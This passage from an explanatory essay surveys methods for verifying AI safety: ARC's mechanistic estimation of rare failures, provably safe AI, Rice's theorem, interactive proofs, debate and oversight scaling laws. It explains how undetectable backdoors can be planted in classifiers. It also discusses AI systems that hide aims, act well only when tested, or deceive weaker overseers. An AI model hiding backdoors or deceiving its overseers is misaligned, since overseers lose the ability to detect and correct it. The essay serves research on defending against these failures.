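The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, is trying to avoid these worst-case assumptions. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, it describes its research as an attempt to combine interpretability with formal verification. It wants to calculate from a network's weights how the network will probably behave, assuming that parts of the network are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

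Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. If each has a chance of one in a million, and the three are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Someone who could only run the system would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate this. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million.

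The conditions may not be independent. A system with a hidden aim might make all three hold at once, in which case the chance of a catastrophe could be as high as one in a million. ARC argues that such a connection would have a cause somewhere in the network, and that a good enough explanation would include it.

People would not have to understand these explanations. ARC expects them to be in a formal language and perhaps as long and as hard to read as the network itself. An algorithm would turn them into estimates. This goal is very different from teaching people an invention. If ARC achieved it, people could predict a dangerous failure without learning how the system works.

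In its estimates, ARC never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose someone tries 100 inputs and the network outputs 1 each time. Ordinary sampling would estimate an average of 1. Without an explanation for the pattern, ARC's method would adjust its estimate only for those 100 inputs, so an initial estimate of 0 would stay close to 0 for the full set. This makes sense for a network that may have learned to behave well whenever people are testing it, though it seems perverse for an ordinary one.

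ARC's main result so far is a method that beats sampling on networks with random weights. The method tracks the distribution of possible activations from layer to layer. For example, suppose a unit with weights 2 and −1 receives two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with average 0 and variance 1. The weighted sum has variance 2² + 1² = 5. If the unit replaces negative values with zero, we can calculate its average output without running it, and the result is √(5/(2π)), or about 0.89. In a whole network the activations no longer follow exact bell curves, so the method also tracks the most important deviations.

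*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows that mechanistic estimation takes less time than sampling to reach a given accuracy, by a factor that grows with the width of the network. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. In some cases, the method matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It did even better on rare events. With the computation needed for *N* samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%, whereas the *N* samples would probably include no such event.

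Depth is a problem, however. In 2026, ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to estimate the average outputs of random networks with 32 layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* says that the best entries in the first phase tended to use variations of sampling, and that the organisers therefore made the networks wider and shallower for the second phase. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the advantage of one of the organisers' methods fell from 46-fold on networks with four layers to 1.3-fold on networks with 32.

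A more basic limitation is that random networks haven't learned anything, whereas training creates the kinds of structure that the current method ignores. ARC hopes to supply that structure as extra advice, updated after each training step, but it doesn't yet have a working method. Someone who used to work at ARC also argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that the explanation would have to include any scheming but leave out countless other details, even though none of these contribute to the model's performance in training. An ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the organisation now has much clearer answers to most such questions.

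In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He thinks every network's behaviour very probably has an explanation, but puts the chance that finding one is practical below 50%. He writes that, for now, the only way to predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve a simple class of mathematics problems is to run it.

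### Proving that an AI's actions are safe

Even a complete guarantee about a network's outputs would not show what effects those outputs have in the world. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending proof to those effects. They start from the fact that even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem, and that checking a proof takes little computation. People could therefore let AI write both a program and a proof that the program meets its specification, as long as the AI didn't write the proof checker. Software that comes with such a proof is called proof-carrying code.

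They expect the final program to be ordinary code rather than a neural network. In their view, networks are powerful because they are easy to train, and once training has found a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as well. Developers would use interpretability to extract the algorithm, have AI turn it into verified code, and deploy that code. Special hardware would run only programs that come with a proof. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus. Design software, computer chips and DNA synthesis machines would each require a proof of safety, so the plan could fail at any of these stages.

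AI can now write very long formal proofs, a part of this vision that arrived sooner than many people expected. Extracting algorithms from networks has gone much more slowly. It has worked only for small networks and simple tasks, and nobody has turned a capable language model into readable code. Tegmark and Omohundro expect such a conversion to lose no performance, but that is plausible only if ordinary code can express the network's knowledge efficiently.

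They also argue that proof is the *only* path to controllable AI, which is less convincing. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have a finite number of states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable AI might find. But for a finite machine, the only proof might be a list of every state it can reach, which could be too long for any computer to write. A system could therefore be safe without anyone ever finding a proof, or have a flaw that no attacker would ever find.

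*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, turns the general idea into a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it won't.

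Suppose an AI controls an insulin pump. The world model would describe how insulin, food and exercise change a patient's blood sugar. The specification might require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar stays below one in a million per day. The verifier would then examine the AI's rule for choosing doses. Nobody would have to know how the AI found that rule, so this could work even if the AI had invented it.

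The proof would be only as good as the world model. Alcohol can also lower blood sugar, so if the model left it out, a patient could be harmed even though every step of the proof was valid. Thompson's evolved circuit is a real example of the same problem, because a standard model of the chip would have left out the influence of its unconnected cells. An inventive system is especially likely to use effects that people left out of their models, because finding such effects is part of what makes it inventive.

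Specifying harm is just as difficult. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with clear requirements, such as a rule that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. A rule that a DNA synthesis machine must never make anything dangerous is much harder to state, because it would have to define danger for molecules nobody has studied. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) says that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well, and that the most neglected part of ARC's research is the question of what to align a system to.

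These objections are strongest against a proof that a general-purpose AI will never cause harm. They matter less for a narrow system, such as a pump or a lock, in a setting that engineers already model well. An AI restricted to such settings could invent little outside them, but developers could let the inventing AI work in isolation and require a proof only for the narrow device it designs.

### What Rice's theorem and hidden backdoors rule out

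Some limits would remain even with a perfect specification. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others don't, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose an inspector program could always tell whether another program would ever delete a user's files. For any program *P*, we could write a new one that runs *P* in isolation and then deletes the files. The new program deletes them only if *P* stops, so the inspector could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

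Rice's theorem rules out a universal inspector, but an inspector can still prove things about particular programs and reject any program it can't verify. Developers can also write programs that are easy to prove safe, as proof-carrying code requires. A single pass of a neural network has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. The obstacle there is the amount of computation, which the theorem doesn't address.

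Backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a secret trigger, are a more direct threat to inspection. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest developer can add one to any classifier so that testing won't reveal it. The altered classifier checks its input for a valid digital signature and, if it finds one, gives whatever answer the developer wants. Without the secret key, finding an input that triggers the backdoor would be as hard as forging a signature.

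Anyone who read that classifier's code might notice the part that checks signatures. But for some simple networks with a random first layer, Goldwasser and colleagues hid a backdoor even from people who can see every weight and all the training data. The developer chooses first-layer weights that contain a secret pattern, and under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can distinguish them from truly random ones. So no efficient method could reliably certify from the weights alone that one of these networks has no backdoor, because it would also certify networks that have one.

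These results assume that someone planted the backdoor deliberately. They don't show that ordinary training produces undetectable backdoors, or that a large language model could hide one from people who can read its weights. They also don't rule out other defences. A customer could supply the random numbers or watch the training. It is sometimes possible to disable a backdoor without finding it, for instance by adding random noise to the inputs.

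*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* draws a similar conclusion from obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond what it does. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, inspecting the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore wants to record new structure as training creates it. That record would give an auditor information that the theorems about finished weights don't take into account.

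### Auditors that are weaker but not verified

When nobody can write a formal specification, people may have to rely on a trusted auditor that is less capable than the system it examines. Interactive proofs show that an auditor can sometimes make up for its lack of ability by asking questions.

For example, suppose a colour-blind person wants to know whether two otherwise identical balls have different colours. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks a friend whether she did. If the colours differ, the friend can always answer correctly. If they don't, the friend can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. She can be almost certain of the answer without seeing the difference herself.

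*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) sets out the formal requirements. A trusted verifier exchanges messages with a more powerful prover. The verifier must usually accept true claims and usually reject false ones, whatever the prover does. With a single message, as in an ordinary written proof, the verifier can check problems whose solutions are easy to confirm. With many rounds of questions, it can check any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take far too long. If it can question two provers separately, it can check even harder problems.

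These guarantees require a precise mathematical question, so they don't apply to one like "Is this research plan safe?" Hammond and Adam-Day study verifiers that are neural networks and learn what to ask from labelled examples, which could extend the idea to informal tasks such as checking code against a written description. But a learned verifier with a low average error can still accept some false claims, and a stronger prover may be able to find them.

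In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that exposing a false argument is easier than constructing a convincing one. Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this with questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and weaker AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%.

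Much of that gain may have come from the debaters being able to read and quote the text. In later experiments that Hammond and Adam-Day review, Kenton and colleagues also tested judges that had the same information as the debaters but were less capable, which is closer to the situation of people overseeing an inventive system. Debate worked better than a single AI adviser, but only a little better than letting the judge answer alone. Those debaters had no special training. Arnesen and colleagues found that training debaters to win made their judges more accurate, but training single advisers in the same way did not.

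The soundness of a formal checker doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, but a weak overseer does worse as the gap in ability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this decline in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games in which one AI tries to deceive another. They rated general ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91% of the available points. They also considered a chain of overseers, in which each model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then helps to check the next.

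With a gap of 400 points and the best choice of chain, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in finding backdoors in code and 9.4% in a wargame. The rates were lower still for larger gaps. The differences between the games suggest that the type of task matters a great deal, and that developers could gain more by turning a problem into something like a debate than by slightly improving the overseer.

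The exact percentages are less reliable, because they come from fitted curves and models that are now old. The games also had a known right answer, so the researchers could count how often the overseer lost. With a real invention, developers might never find out that the system had misled its overseer, so they couldn't measure the failure rate.
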